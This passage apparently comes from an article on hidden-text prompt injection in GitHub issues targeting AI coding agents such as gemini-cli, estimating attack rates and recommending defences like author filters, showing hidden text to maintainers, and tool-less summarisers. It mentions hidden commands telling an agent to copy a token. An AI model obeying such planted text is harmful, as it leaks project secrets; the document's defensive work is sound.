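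The average covers projects that differ widely. Four of the 43 attacks were on gemini-cli, in items numbered from #21573 in March to #28901 in August. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so gemini-cli had roughly one attack for every 2,400 items. If 3.4% of the project's items contain hidden text, about one warning in 80 would be for a real attack. This is a rough estimate from only four attacks, and gemini-cli's share of items with hidden text may be quite different, but a prominent project could reasonably decide that checking 80 items to find one attack is worth the time.

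For other projects, a better warning would use the same information as an author filter. The program can ignore hidden text that matches the template or comes from the project's own people and bots, and report the rest. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to list the hidden markers and template comments they rely on and to treat anything else as an anomaly worth checking. Their published tool, ipi-scan, can help with the list.

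The program should also print the hidden text, not just report that it exists. A maintainer can dismiss leftover template text such as "describe the bug here" in a second, and would recognise a command to copy a token about as quickly. This works less well when the payload is encoded or looks like an ordinary part of a feature request. Asking an AI model to summarise long hidden passages would save time, but it would also expose the model to the payload, so the model should have no tools.

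None of this helps an agent that starts as soon as an outsider opens an issue, because nobody checks the text before the agent runs. A project can remove outsiders' hidden text automatically, but it has to rely on narrowly scoped tokens and restricted triggers to handle whatever gets through.
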